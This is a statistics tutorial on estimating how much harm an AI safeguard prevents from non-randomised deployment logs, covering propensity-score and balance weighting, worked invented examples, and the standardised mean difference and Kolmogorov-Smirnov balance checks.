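# Estimating the effect of an AI safeguard from non-randomised logs: balance weighting and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov check

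## The question and why raw logs mislead

Companies that run large language models (AI systems that write text in response to a user's prompt) use safeguards meant to keep harmful output from reaching users. They train the models to decline certain requests, and they run separate programs that block or divert whatever looks dangerous. A developer or an outside auditor may want to know how much harm a given safeguard prevents. The most reliable way to find out is a randomised experiment, in which chance alone decides which prompts the safeguard is applied to.

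Often nobody has run a randomised experiment on the safeguard. Kireyev (2026) gives some reasons in *RAW*, a study of how users react when chatbots refuse them. An experiment on a refusal policy means deliberately answering risky prompts that the model would otherwise decline, and companies that reach a model only through another firm's interface cannot change how it refuses. Operators usually do have a deployment log, which records real prompts, the model's responses, and whether the safeguard was active for each.

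An unweighted comparison of outcomes in a non-randomised log can be wrong enough to make a good safeguard look harmful. Balance weighting is a way to make the comparison fair. The analyst gives some prompts more weight and others less until the prompts with the safeguard and those without it look alike on everything in the record, and only then compares outcomes. A balance check tests whether the two groups do look alike. The most common check, the standardised mean difference, compares averages, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares whole distributions. In *How balance and sample size impact bias*, Markoulidakis, Holmans and colleagues (2021) concluded from simulations that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the better check.

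### One row, two outcomes

A deployment log has one row per prompt and response. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes such data with three variables, which also suit a safeguard. X is the context, meaning whatever the system recorded before the model answered, such as the prompt, the earlier conversation and the type of account. A is the treatment, 1 if the safeguard was active for that prompt and 0 if not. Y is the outcome, for instance 1 if the response was harmful and 0 if harmless.

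Behind each row stand two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to this prompt with the safeguard, Y(0) what would happen without it, and the effect of the safeguard on the prompt is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network and the model, with its safeguard active, declines. The log then contains Y(1) and not Y(0): nobody saw what the unguarded model would have written. *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) treats causal inference as a missing-data problem for exactly this reason, and statisticians often call it the fundamental problem of causal inference. (A prompt, unlike a patient, can at least go through the model a second time.)

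Since one row cannot reveal its own effect, analysts estimate averages. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all prompts:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average. The average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT, takes the same mean over only those prompts that met the safeguard:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

The ATE compares outcomes when every prompt goes through the safeguard with outcomes when none does. The ATT is the safeguard's average effect on the prompts that actually went through it. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also defines the average effect on the untreated, which an operator needs when deciding whether to extend a safeguard to the rest of its traffic. Researchers confuse these quantities fairly often. *Propensity-score matching analysis in COVID-19-related studies* (2024),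 a review of medical papers, warns that the ATT and the ATE usually differ because the people who get a treatment are generally unlike the population at large. Prompts that go through a safeguard are likewise generally unlike the operator's traffic as a whole.

### A policy, a refusal and a monitor

Before anyone can estimate an effect they have to say what the treatment is, and with safeguards this is less obvious than it sounds.

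A refusal policy is a trained disposition that determines which requests a model declines and how. The policy applies to every prompt sent to the model, including the harmless ones it answers as usual, so the untreated condition is a model with a different policy. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a change from refusal-based training to "safe-completions", an approach that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on whether the user's intentions are good or bad. OpenAI compared its production model gpt-5-thinking with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran controlled experiments. The experiments were necessary because the two production models differ in many ways besides how they refuse, so the gap between them is not the effect of the policy alone.

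Kireyev studies the effect of a single refusal within one conversation. The treatment A is 1 if the model's first response is a refusal, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. The resulting ATT is the loss of engagement among conversations where the model did refuse, which Kireyev distinguishes from the effect of changing a policy. If the outcome were harmful output instead, the estimate would be close to a tautology, because a refused prompt gets no harmful answer almost by definition.

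A monitoring layer sits outside the model and reads prompts, responses or both. OpenAI lists its detection systems separately from training the model to refuse, and says that when activity looks unsafe it may block the output, send the prompt to a less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Its coding agent Codex has both safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, while automated classifiers route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. Other monitors only write a log entry and cannot change the current response, so any effect must come later, for example when staff close an account.

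Analysts of a monitoring layer can also confuse a safeguard that is active with one that has intervened. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that hand flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no handover, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as it would have with the classifiers off. Suppose a handover happens in 5% of sessions and lowers the rate of harmful responses in those sessions by 20 percentage points. Having the classifiers active then lowers the rate across all sessions by 1 point. An auditor who reports one figure as the other is wrong by a factor of twenty. Below, "treated" means that the safeguard was active for a prompt, whether or not it intervened.

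### A safeguard that works and looks harmful

An invented log contains 10,000 prompts, 8,000 of them ordinary and 2,000 risky. The operator switched the safeguard on for a quarter of the ordinary prompts and three quarters of the risky ones. This choice was not random. The operator may have applied the safeguard mainly to accounts with earlier warnings. The safeguard halves the rate of harmful outputs for both kinds of prompt, from 1% to 0.5% for ordinary prompts and from 20% to 10% for risky ones.

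| Kind of prompt | Treated | Harmful outputs, treated | Untreated | Harmful outputs, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 6,000 | 60 (1%) |
| Risky | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| All | 3,500 | 160 (4.57%) | 6,500 | 160 (2.46%) |

The safeguard halves the rate of harmful outputs for both ordinary and risky prompts. But the bottom row, which combines them, shows a rate of 4.57% with the safeguard and 2.46% without it, so the safeguard appears to nearly double the harm. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because risky prompts make up 43% of the treated group and less than 8% of the untreated group. Riskiness is a confounder because it affects both whether the safeguard was active and how likely a harmful output was.

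Because the example is invented, both potential outcomes are known and the true effects can be calculated. Without the safeguard, the 10,000 prompts would yield 480 harmful outputs (80 from ordinary prompts and 400 from risky ones), a rate of 4.8%. With the safeguard on for every prompt, they would yield 240 (40 and 200), or 2.4%. The ATE is therefore minus 2.4 percentage points. The 3,500 treated prompts yielded 160 harmful outputs in the log, or 4.57%, and would have yielded 320, or 9.14%, without the safeguard, so the ATT is minus 4.57 points. The ATT is almost twice the ATE because the treated group has a larger share of risky prompts, for which the safeguard lowers the rate by ten points, compared with half a point for ordinary prompts. Extending the safeguard to the 6,500 untreated prompts would lower their rate by only about 1.2 points.

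A short identity shows where the raw comparison goes astray:

raw difference = ATT + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The part in brackets is the gap in harm that the two groups would have had without any safeguard. In the example it is 9.14 − 2.46, or 6.68 points, and adding it to the ATT of −4.57 gives the misleading +2.11. A larger log would not shrink this gap. Ten million prompts in the same proportions would give the same two rates and the same wrong estimate, with a narrower margin of error.

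The same problem arises outside safeguards. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, a program that picks a model for each query and may send the harder ones to the larger model. The larger model can then look worse in a naive reading of the log because it received harder queries. Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In a medical example from Markoulidakis and colleagues, people with severe illness find it harder to exercise, so comparing those who exercise with those who do not may overstate what exercise does for the disease. An auditor therefore cannot assume that confounding always makes a safeguard look worse, though it will tend to when the operator applies the safeguard to riskier cases.

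When the only confounder has two values, an analyst can easily remove the bias by comparing treated with untreated prompts within each kind, then averaging the two differences in proportion to each kind's share of the log. This gives 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.4, the true ATE. Real prompts differ in so many ways that most such groups would be empty, so analysts use weights instead.

### What the log has to satisfy

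No reweighting recovers the effect unless three assumptions hold.

The first condition is no unmeasured confounding. Among prompts with the same recorded features, whether the safeguard was active must be unrelated to how each prompt would have turned out with or without it. In symbols, the pair Y(0), Y(1) is independent of A given X. The invented log meets this condition if a column marks each prompt as ordinary or risky and nothing else related to harm influenced the operator's choice. Without that column, no method can recover the figure of −2.4 from the log.

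Overlap, also called positivity, requires the probability of treatment given X to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of prompt. In the example, this probability is 25% for ordinary prompts and 75% for risky ones. If the operator had covered all 2,000 risky prompts, the log would contain no unguarded risky prompts, so it couldn't be used to estimate their 20% rate without the safeguard. Estimating the ATT requires only that every kind of treated prompt had some chance of going untreated, so it is still possible if the safeguard never covers some kinds of prompt.

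The remaining assumption, called the stable unit treatment value assumption, is that "safeguard active" means the same thing in every row and that the treatment of one prompt does not alter the outcome of another. Kireyev acknowledges that chat logs meet it only roughly. Refusals that count as one treatment vary in wording and length, and the same user appears in many conversations, so a refusal in one may change what the user does in the next.

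Liu and colleagues write that neither of these conditions, the absence of unmeasured confounding and overlap, can be tested directly. The analyst has to judge them from knowledge of the field and, for overlap, can also look at the estimated probabilities of treatment. Markoulidakis and colleagues take good balance after weighting as a sufficient indication that both conditions hold, given the observed covariates. Good balance seems too weak a basis for that conclusion. If the invented log had no risk column, the two groups might balance perfectly on prompt length and language while the treated group's share of risky prompts was still more than five times the untreated group's. Neither the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic nor any other balance check can measure balance on a variable that is missing from the log.

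### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Two real products come close to the example's set-up. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If we treat Fable's log as the treated group and Mythos's as the untreated group, the difference between them may reflect who uses each product as well as the effect of the safeguards, even though the model is the same.

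Mythos and Fable have different users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for security applicants, invites security teams, penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission) and others whose legitimate work Claude has blocked. These people ask for exploit code far more often than the general public does. If the outcome is "the response contains working attack code", Mythos's log would show more of it even if Fable's safeguards did nothing, so the safeguards would look more effective than they are. If the outcome is real misuse, the safeguards would probably look less effective than they are, because Anthropic verifies applicants' identities and asks what they will use the model for, so Mythos users are presumably less likely than the public to attack anyone. Matching prompts by their text would not solve the problem, because a penetration tester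 and a thief can type the same request, and most of what distinguishes them is not in the text.

The treatment also isn't uniform. The verification program has three tiers that each adjust the safeguards differently, and approved users may still run into refusals and blocks, so "untreated" covers several conditions. The fallback for treated queries varies too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cybersecurity queries mostly go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, while customers who build on the programming interface configure the fallback themselves. Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, so a log of Fable 5 traffic from July to September would pool two quite different safeguards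 under one label.

Benchmarks give both versions of the model the same tasks, which avoids the problem of differences between their users. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. That 0.7-point gap measures capability lost on a fixed set of science problems, not how much misuse the safeguards prevent among Fable's users.

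## How balance weighting builds a fair comparison

To reweight a deployment log, an analyst chooses the covariates, estimates the weights, checks whether the weighted groups match and how much precision the weighting has lost, and only then looks at outcomes. Markoulidakis, Taiyari and colleagues (2020) set out this order for health research in *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* and advise analysts to try several weighting methods before choosing one. Outcomes come last because an analyst who could see the estimated effect while adjusting the weights might stop, knowingly or not, at the version that makes the safeguard look best. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, acknowledge that looking at outcomes early could improve the weights, but judge that the gain typically doesn't justify this risk.

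Every covariate must describe conditions before the safeguard could act. The text of the prompt, the age of the account and its earlier warnings all qualify. Response length does not, because the safeguard can cause refusals, which tend to be short. Balancing the groups on response length would remove part of the safeguard's effect along with the confounding. If the safeguard computes the risk score, untreated rows will have no score, so the analyst has to run the same scorer over the whole log.

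### From propensity scores to weights

The propensity score, e(X), is the probability that the safeguard is active for a prompt with recorded features X. A prompt gets a large weight when few prompts of its kind ended up in its group, because it has to stand in for the others. For the ATE, the weights are:

treated: 1 / e(X)
untreated: 1 / (1 − e(X))

For the ATT, the treated prompts stay as they are and only the untreated ones change:

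treated: 1
untreated: e(X) / (1 − e(X))

In the invented log, with scores of 0.25 for ordinary prompts and 0.75 for risky ones, the ATE weights give this:

| Kind and group | Prompts | Weight | Weighted prompts | Weighted harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, treated | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Risky, treated | 1,500 | 1.33 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Ordinary, untreated | 6,000 | 1.33 | 8,000 | 80 |
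| Risky, untreated | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 400 |

Each group now has the same mix of prompts as the whole log, with 8,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 risky ones. The weighted rate of harmful outputs is 2.4% with the safeguard and 4.8% without it, and the difference is the true ATE of minus 2.4 points.

With ATT weights, each untreated ordinary prompt counts as a third of a prompt and each untreated risky prompt counts as three. The weighted untreated group then has 2,000 ordinary and 1,500 risky prompts, the same as the treated group. Its harmful rate is 9.14%. Subtracting this from the treated group's 4.57% gives the true ATT, −4.57 percentage points.

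### What the weights cost in precision

Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted prompts can swing it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 3,500 treated prompts in the example, the ATE weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 34,667, so the effective sample size is about 2,885. For the 6,500 untreated prompts, it is about 5,357. Under a related formula from Li and colleagues, the variance of the estimated difference grows by 21%, which widens the margin of error by about 10%.

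Both formulas use only the weights, so the analyst can apply them before seeing any outcome. But they assume that outcomes are equally variable for every prompt, which can badly understate the loss of precision. In the example, whether an output is harmful varies far more among risky prompts than among ordinary ones, and the 500 untreated risky prompts have the largest weights in their group. Weighting therefore increases the variance of the untreated group's harm rate about fourfold, while the effective sample size implies an increase of about a fifth. An auditor of rare harms should expect wider margins of error than the effective sample size implies.

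### Where the weights come from

The analyst in the example could read the propensity scores off a table of counts, but with a real log the analyst has to estimate either the scores or the weights directly. Markoulidakis and colleagues tried four of the five methods below on 10,152 adolescents in two treatment programmes for substance use, balancing 20 covariates to estimate an ATE. The last column shows the effective sample size as a share of that sample.

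| Method | What it balances by construction | Population it describes | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Nothing, unless the model is right | Whole log or treated prompts | 60% |
| Covariate balancing propensity score | Chosen means, closely or exactly | Whole log or treated prompts | 74–76% |
| Boosted trees | Nothing, but the analyst can tune for balance | Whole log or treated prompts | 76–78% |
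| Entropy balancing | Chosen moments, exactly | Whole log or treated prompts | 76–80% |
| Overlap weights from a logistic model | Means of all covariates in the model, exactly | Prompts that could have gone either way | Not tried |

**Logistic regression** treats the log-odds of treatment as a weighted sum of the covariates, and picks the coefficients that make the recorded treatments most probable. The formulas above then turn the scores into weights. If the model has the wrong shape, the groups may not match. For example, if an operator covers mostly brand-new and very old accounts, a model with a single straight-line term for account age cannot reproduce that pattern. Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, point out that even slight errors of this kind can substantially bias the estimated effect. In the adolescent data, logistic regression had the smallest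 effective sample size and was the only method to leave a standardised mean difference above 0.1, the tutorial's limit.

Imai and Ratkovic designed the **covariate balancing propensity score** to fix this. It usually keeps the logistic form but uses coefficients that both predict treatment and bring the weighted covariate means of the two groups together. According to the documentation for their software, *CBPS*, this spares the analyst from repeatedly fitting a model and checking balance. By default the method balances means. To match the spread of prompt lengths as well, the analyst has to add squared terms, and each added term makes good balance harder to reach.

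**Boosted trees** can capture curves and interactions without the analyst specifying a formula. The algorithm starts from the overall share of treated prompts and adds small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the trees before it. The main setting is the number of trees, which must be large enough to capture real patterns in which prompts were treated but small enough to avoid fitting noise. The analyst can choose the number that best predicts treatment, or the number that minimises either the average standardised mean difference or the maximum Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

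**Entropy balancing** calculates weights without a propensity score. To estimate the ATT, it minimises the sum of w log w, which keeps the weights on the untreated prompts as even as possible, while making the weighted untreated means equal the treated means. Matching the first moment of prompt length equalises the mean, adding the second also equalises the variance, and adding the third also equalises the skewness (how much longer one tail is than the other). In the adolescent data, each further moment reduced precision. The effective share fell from 80% with means alone to 77% and then 76%, while the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic fell from 0.05 to 0.03. If no set of weights satisfies all the equalities, the method has no solution, but *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) describes a looser version that allows a small difference on each covariate.

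**Overlap weights** give each treated prompt the weight 1 − e(X) and each untreated prompt the weight e(X), so a prompt that was almost certain to be in its group gets almost no weight. Li and colleagues proved that when the scores come from an ordinary logistic regression, these weights give both groups the same mean for every covariate in the model. The weights also stay between 0 and 1, whereas inverse-probability weights can become very large. In a survey of medical spending that Li and colleagues analysed, ATE weights gave one woman among 1,446 Asian respondents almost a third of that group's total weight, because her body mass index was so unusual for the group. With overlap weights, the largest share was 0.09%.

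The drawback of overlap weights is that they estimate the effect among prompts that had a real chance of either getting the safeguard or not, rather than among all prompts. In the invented log this effect happens to equal the ATE, because the two coverage rates, 25% and 75%, are equally far from one half. If the operator had covered 95% of the risky prompts, risky prompts would make up only 6% of the overlap population. The estimate would be about minus 1.1 points, while the ATE stayed at minus 2.4. An auditor who reported the smaller figure as the effect on all traffic would understate the benefit by more than half.

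Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, found in simulations that overlap weights consistently had less bias and smaller errors than ATE weights when the propensity model was wrong. They were testing a suspicion among some statisticians that a wrong model would affect overlap weights more than other weights, since the propensity score also defines the population these weights target.

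### Tuning for balance or for prediction

An analyst who uses boosted trees can choose the number of trees by how well the model predicts treatment in held-out data or by how well the weights balance the groups. Griffin, McCaffrey and colleagues (2017) compared these two methods in *Chasing Balance and Other Recommendations for Improving Nonparametric Propensity Score Models*, using simulated data modelled on teenagers in drug treatment. They generated 1,000 datasets per scenario, each with 1,000 people.

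The hardest case compared teenagers who stayed off drugs for a year with those who did not. The abstainers were so unusual that no weights could make them resemble the whole population. The true ATE was zero. Griffin and colleagues measured the typical error of the estimates as root mean squared error, in standard deviations of the outcome. With only the four relevant covariates in the model, the error was 0.226 when they tuned the trees for ATE balance, 0.327 when they tuned for ATT balance, and 0.505 when they tuned for prediction. The balance target should therefore match the effect the analyst wants.

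Even the best of these results was poor, with an average bias of 0.22 that made up nearly all of its error. Griffin and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the treatment from such a case. About 84% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect, but only because the standard errors were on average 2.7 times too large. In an easier scenario, where the groups overlapped well, the choice of tuning hardly mattered for the ATE (0.023 for balance and 0.022 for prediction).

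The models tuned for prediction gave worse estimates, even though their scores were closer to the true ones. Griffin and colleagues suspect that overfitting helps the models tuned for balance. In a limited sample, the groups differ partly by chance, and a model tuned for balance corrects for those chance differences as well as the systematic ones.

In their 2016 post *To Balance or Not to Balance?* on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, Diaz and Kelly recommend the opposite. They argue that a weighted estimate is only as good as its propensity scores, so the analyst should predict treatment as accurately as possible. Balancing methods equalise a short list of quantities, and choosing that list is as hard as choosing the right form for a model.

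Diaz and Kelly tested this on 10,000 simulated datasets in which the treatment had no effect and the analyst saw only distorted versions of the four true covariates. A flexible regression method did best, and a procedure that combines several prediction methods came a close second. Entropy balancing did badly, even though its weights would pass any check on the means. But two other flexible prediction methods, random forests and support vector machines, also did badly, and the covariate balancing propensity score beat ordinary logistic regression. When Diaz and Kelly supplied the true covariates, the balancing methods beat everything else, including a correct logistic model. They dismiss that result as "merely a theoretical curiosity", because analysts almost never have covariates in exactly the right form.

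A theorem explains both halves of their experiment. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved that entropy balancing converges on the true ATT if either the log-odds of treatment or the untreated outcome is a linear function of the quantities it balances. Both conditions held with the true covariates, and neither held with the distorted ones. The experiment is therefore evidence against balancing the means of the wrong quantities. It doesn't contradict Griffin and colleagues, who used the same flexible model throughout and changed only its tuning. Together, the two studies favour using a flexible model for a deployment log and tuning it for balance on more than the means.

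Newer balancing methods have not clearly improved on ordinary inverse probability weights. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016) proposes fitting the score to a balance criterion and reports that this is much more robust in finite samples than the usual fit. Peyrot, Porcher and Petit (2024), in *Benchmarking covariates balancing methods, a simulation study*, compared that method and two other recent ones with ordinary weights in 36 scenarios and found no significant advantage. On a separate simulated dataset about infant weight, where the true ATE was 165, ordinary weights gave 164.7 and the tailored method gave 196.0, the same as no weighting. Peyrot and colleagues had fixed some of the tailored method's settings to save computing time, which may explain part of the failure.

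### Which covariates to include

The weighting should include the covariates that affect the outcome, especially those that also influenced where the safeguard was active. Li and colleagues suggest adding any squared terms and interactions that the analyst expects to affect the outcome.

Adding a covariate that predicts treatment but not the outcome makes the estimate worse. Suppose half of each kind of prompt in the invented log went through a data centre that got the safeguard early, and half through one that got it late. The centre has no influence on whether an output is harmful. An ordinary prompt has a 45% chance of treatment at the early centre and 5% at the late one, while a risky prompt has a 95% chance at the early centre and 55% at the late one. The overall counts and the confounding are the same as before. But if the analyst adds the data centre to the model, some weights rise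 from 4 to 20, and the effective sample size of the treated group drops from 2,885 to about 1,090. The extra covariate removes no bias. It can even amplify bias from a hidden confounder, because it removes harmless variation in treatment, and the confounder then accounts for more of the variation that remains.

Covariates that predict neither treatment nor outcome also increase the error. When Griffin and colleagues added 86 of them to their hardest case, the error rose from 0.226 to 0.291 with tuning for balance and from 0.505 to 0.628 with tuning for prediction.

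Often the analyst won't know whether a covariate affects harm. In a log with millions of rows, including it is usually safer than leaving it out, because the estimate will still be precise enough even if an unnecessary covariate reduces its precision.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Once the weights pass the checks, the analyst can compare weighted rates, as in the example, or combine the weights with a model that predicts the outcome from the covariates. Let m1(X) be the predicted rate of harm with the safeguard and m0(X) the predicted rate without it. A doubly robust estimate of the ATE is:

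average of m1(X) − m0(X) over all prompts
\+ weighted average of Y − m1(X) among the treated
− weighted average of Y − m0(X) among the untreated

The first line is the effect estimated from the outcome model alone, and the other two lines use the weights to correct that model's errors. The estimate converges to the true effect if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct.

For example, suppose the weights for the invented log are right, but the outcome model ignores risk and predicts the raw rates, 4.57% with the safeguard and 2.46% without. The model alone gives a misleading effect of +2.11 points. The weighted treated rate is 2.4%, 2.17 points below the treated prediction, and the weighted untreated rate is 4.8%, 2.34 points above the untreated prediction. The correction is therefore −2.17 − 2.34, or −4.51 points, which brings the estimate to −2.4 points. Now suppose the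 outcome model is right, but the weights are wrong because the analyst gave every prompt the same score. The model alone already gives −2.4 points, and its errors average zero within each kind of prompt, so the wrong weights add no bias.

This protection matters most when the scores come from flexible methods. In simulations with 200 observations and a true effect of 2, *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* reports an average estimate of 2.68 from random-forest weights alone. Adding a correct outcome model brought the average to 2.00.

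When both models were wrong in the same simulations, logistic weights alone averaged 1.54 and the doubly robust estimate averaged 2.05. The doubly robust result probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. The propensity model left out two of the nine covariates and the outcome model left out a different two, so every confounder was still in at least one model. Zhao and Percival cite earlier work in which a doubly robust estimator increased the bias from a wrong propensity model.

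For routine use, Markoulidakis and colleagues recommend a simple weighted regression of the outcome on the treatment and all the covariates. They write that nobody has yet established double robustness for weights that don't come from a propensity score, but Zhao and Percival had already proved it for entropy balancing and the ATT. They also showed that adding a linear outcome model built on the same balanced quantities leaves the entropy balancing estimate unchanged. An outcome model can improve the estimate only if it includes something the weights did not balance, such as an interaction between account age and prompt topic.

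## What standardised mean differences and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can each detect

After calculating the weights, the analyst has to check whether the weighted groups match. Two groups can differ in many ways, and each balance statistic measures only one of them. How much a remaining difference matters depends on how the covariate relates to harm. A gap in average prompt length doesn't bias the estimate if length is unrelated to harm, but a small surplus of a rare kind of prompt can bias it badly if those prompts produce most of the harm.

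### The formulas

Take one covariate, with a value x and a weight w for each prompt. For the treated group (1) and the untreated group (0), the analyst calculates:

weighted mean: x̄ = Σwx / Σw

weighted variance: s² = Σw(x − x̄)² / Σw

weighted cumulative share: F(t) = (sum of w over prompts with x ≤ t) / Σw

The balance statistics compare these quantities between the groups:

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

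variance ratio = s₁² / s₀²

KS = the largest value of |F₁(t) − F₀(t)| over all t

*Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* (Linden, 2026) gives these formulas and the usual limits: an absolute SMD below 0.1, a variance ratio between 0.5 and 2, and a KS statistic below 0.1. The KS limit comes from simulations by Markoulidakis and colleagues. A KS statistic of 0.07 means that at some value of the covariate, the shares of the two groups at or below that value differ by seven percentage points.

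Analysts differ over which standard deviation to divide by in the SMD. *Assessing Balance*, the guide to the widely used MatchIt software package, typically uses the treated group's standard deviation when the target is the ATT. It also keeps the same divisor before and after adjustment, so that only a change in the means can change the SMD. The choice of standard deviation makes little difference for most covariates, but it can decide whether the covariate for a rare kind of prompt passes the balance check.

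For simple shifts, the limit of 0.1 is stricter for the SMD than for the KS statistic. For a yes/no covariate, the KS statistic is the difference between the two shares. The standard deviation of such a covariate is never more than 0.5, so the SMD is always at least twice the KS statistic. In the invented log before weighting, where 43% of treated prompts and 8% of untreated prompts are risky, the KS statistic is 0.35 and the SMD is 0.88. When a bell-shaped covariate shifts as a whole by 0.1 standard deviations, the KS statistic is only 0.04, and it doesn't reach 0.1 until the shift is about 0.25 standard deviations. At the usual limits, then, the KS statistic adds nothing to the SMD for shifts like these, but it can detect differences in shape that the SMD misses.

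### From imbalance to bias

To estimate the ATT, the analyst uses the weighted untreated group as a stand-in for what would have happened to the treated prompts without the safeguard. Let m(X) be the true rate of harm without the safeguard among prompts with recorded features X. If there is no unmeasured confounding, m is the same function in both groups, so the stand-in can be wrong only because the groups contain different mixes of X:

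bias = mean of m(X) among the treated − weighted mean of m(X) among the untreated

*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* derives the matching result for the average outcome under treatment. The estimate also contains noise from individual outcomes and sampling, which averages out to zero.

In the invented log, where m is 1% for ordinary prompts and 20% for risky ones, the bias before weighting is the 6.68-point difference between the raw comparison and the true ATT.

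The two groups therefore only need the same average of m, even if they differ in other respects. Because m is unknown, the analyst has to choose a class of functions that probably contains it and check balance for the whole class. *Targeted Function Balancing* (2022) describes weighting methods that target the class directly, by finding low-variance weights that minimise the largest bias from any function in it. A wider class is more likely to contain m, but fewer sets of weights can balance every function in it, and those that can may be more uneven.

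Estimating the ATE requires each weighted group to match the whole log. It isn't enough for the groups to match each other, as they do under overlap weights, so an analyst who wants the ATE should also compare each weighted group with the unweighted log.

### When harm follows a straight line

Suppose that harm rises steadily with a risk score, so that m(X) = a + bX. The bias is then b times the difference in means, or:

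bias = b × (standard deviation used in the SMD) × SMD

If each standard deviation of the risk score adds 2 points to the rate of harm, an SMD of 0.1 produces a bias of 0.2 points. No other feature of the two distributions affects the bias, so the SMD is the only balance check the analyst needs in this case.

Under this formula, the same SMD causes ten times as much bias when b is ten times as large, so one limit cannot suit every covariate. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) suggests that the acceptable imbalance depends to some degree on how strongly the covariate predicts the outcome. The MatchIt documentation recommends a stricter limit of 0.05 for covariates that may be important predictors.

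### When harm jumps

For many prompts, a straight line poorly describes how harm changes with a risk score. Harm may be almost absent until the score gets quite high and then increase sharply.

Suppose the rate of harm is flat except for a jump of 20 percentage points at a score of 0.8. The bias is then 20 points times the difference between the groups in the share of prompts above 0.8. That difference cannot exceed the KS statistic, which is the largest such difference at any threshold.

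A more complicated m is a series of steps up and down at different thresholds, with a smooth curve as the limit of many tiny steps. Each step adds its height times the gap between the groups at that threshold. The sizes of all the steps together make up the total variation of m, written V, which counts every rise and fall as the covariate goes from its lowest value to its highest. Since no gap is larger than the KS statistic:

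|bias| ≤ V × KS

If the harm rate only rises with the score, V is the highest rate minus the lowest. If the rate rises by 20 percentage points and then falls by 20, V is 40 percentage points.

Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues (2026) prove this inequality in *SCAN* using integration by parts, for a method that finds abrupt changes in long time series. In *Integral Probability Metrics Meet Neural Networks*, Paik, Celentano and colleagues (2023) describe the same relationship by treating the KS statistic as an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference in means between two groups over some class of functions. For the KS statistic, that class is the functions with a total variation of at most 1. For any two distributions, some function with total variation V reaches the bound, so it can't be improved without knowing more about m.

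In the invented log, V is 19 points, so the bound allows a bias of up to 1.9 points when the KS statistic is at the usual limit of 0.1. A bias that large would be about 40% of the size of the true ATT, which is −4.57 points.

The bound can also be much larger than the actual bias. For a straight line, V is the slope times the whole range of the covariate. If a few accounts have sent a hundred times as many messages as the rest, that range is very large compared with the standard deviation, and V × KS is too loose to be much use. The SMD gives the exact bias when the relationship is a straight line.

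### Several covariates at once

Real logs have many covariates. The results for a single covariate still hold if each covariate contributes to harm separately, so that m is a sum of functions of one covariate each. If these functions are all linear, the total bias is the sum of the individual biases. Otherwise, it is at most V₁ × KS₁ + V₂ × KS₂ + …, with one term per covariate.

This fails when covariates interact. Suppose harm is common only when a new account asks about hacking, and the weighted groups look like this:

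| | New account, hacking | New account, other topic | Old account, hacking | Old account, other topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Untreated, weighted | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm without the safeguard | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Half of each group comes from new accounts, and half is about hacking. For both covariates, the SMD and the KS statistic are 0 and the variance ratio is 1. But the mean of m is 4.6% among the treated and 1.9% among the untreated, which leaves a bias of 2.7 points.

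Austin produced this kind of failure in simulations that used matching instead of weighting. The treatment had no effect, and the outcome depended on two covariates and their product. When the propensity model left out the product, both covariates had SMDs of 0.04, but the product had an SMD of 0.45 and the estimated effect was 0.35. Including the product reduced the estimate to 0.02. In the faulty analysis, both covariates had variance ratios of 0.65. Austin took these as a sign of trouble, but they would be accepted under the range of 0.5 to 2.

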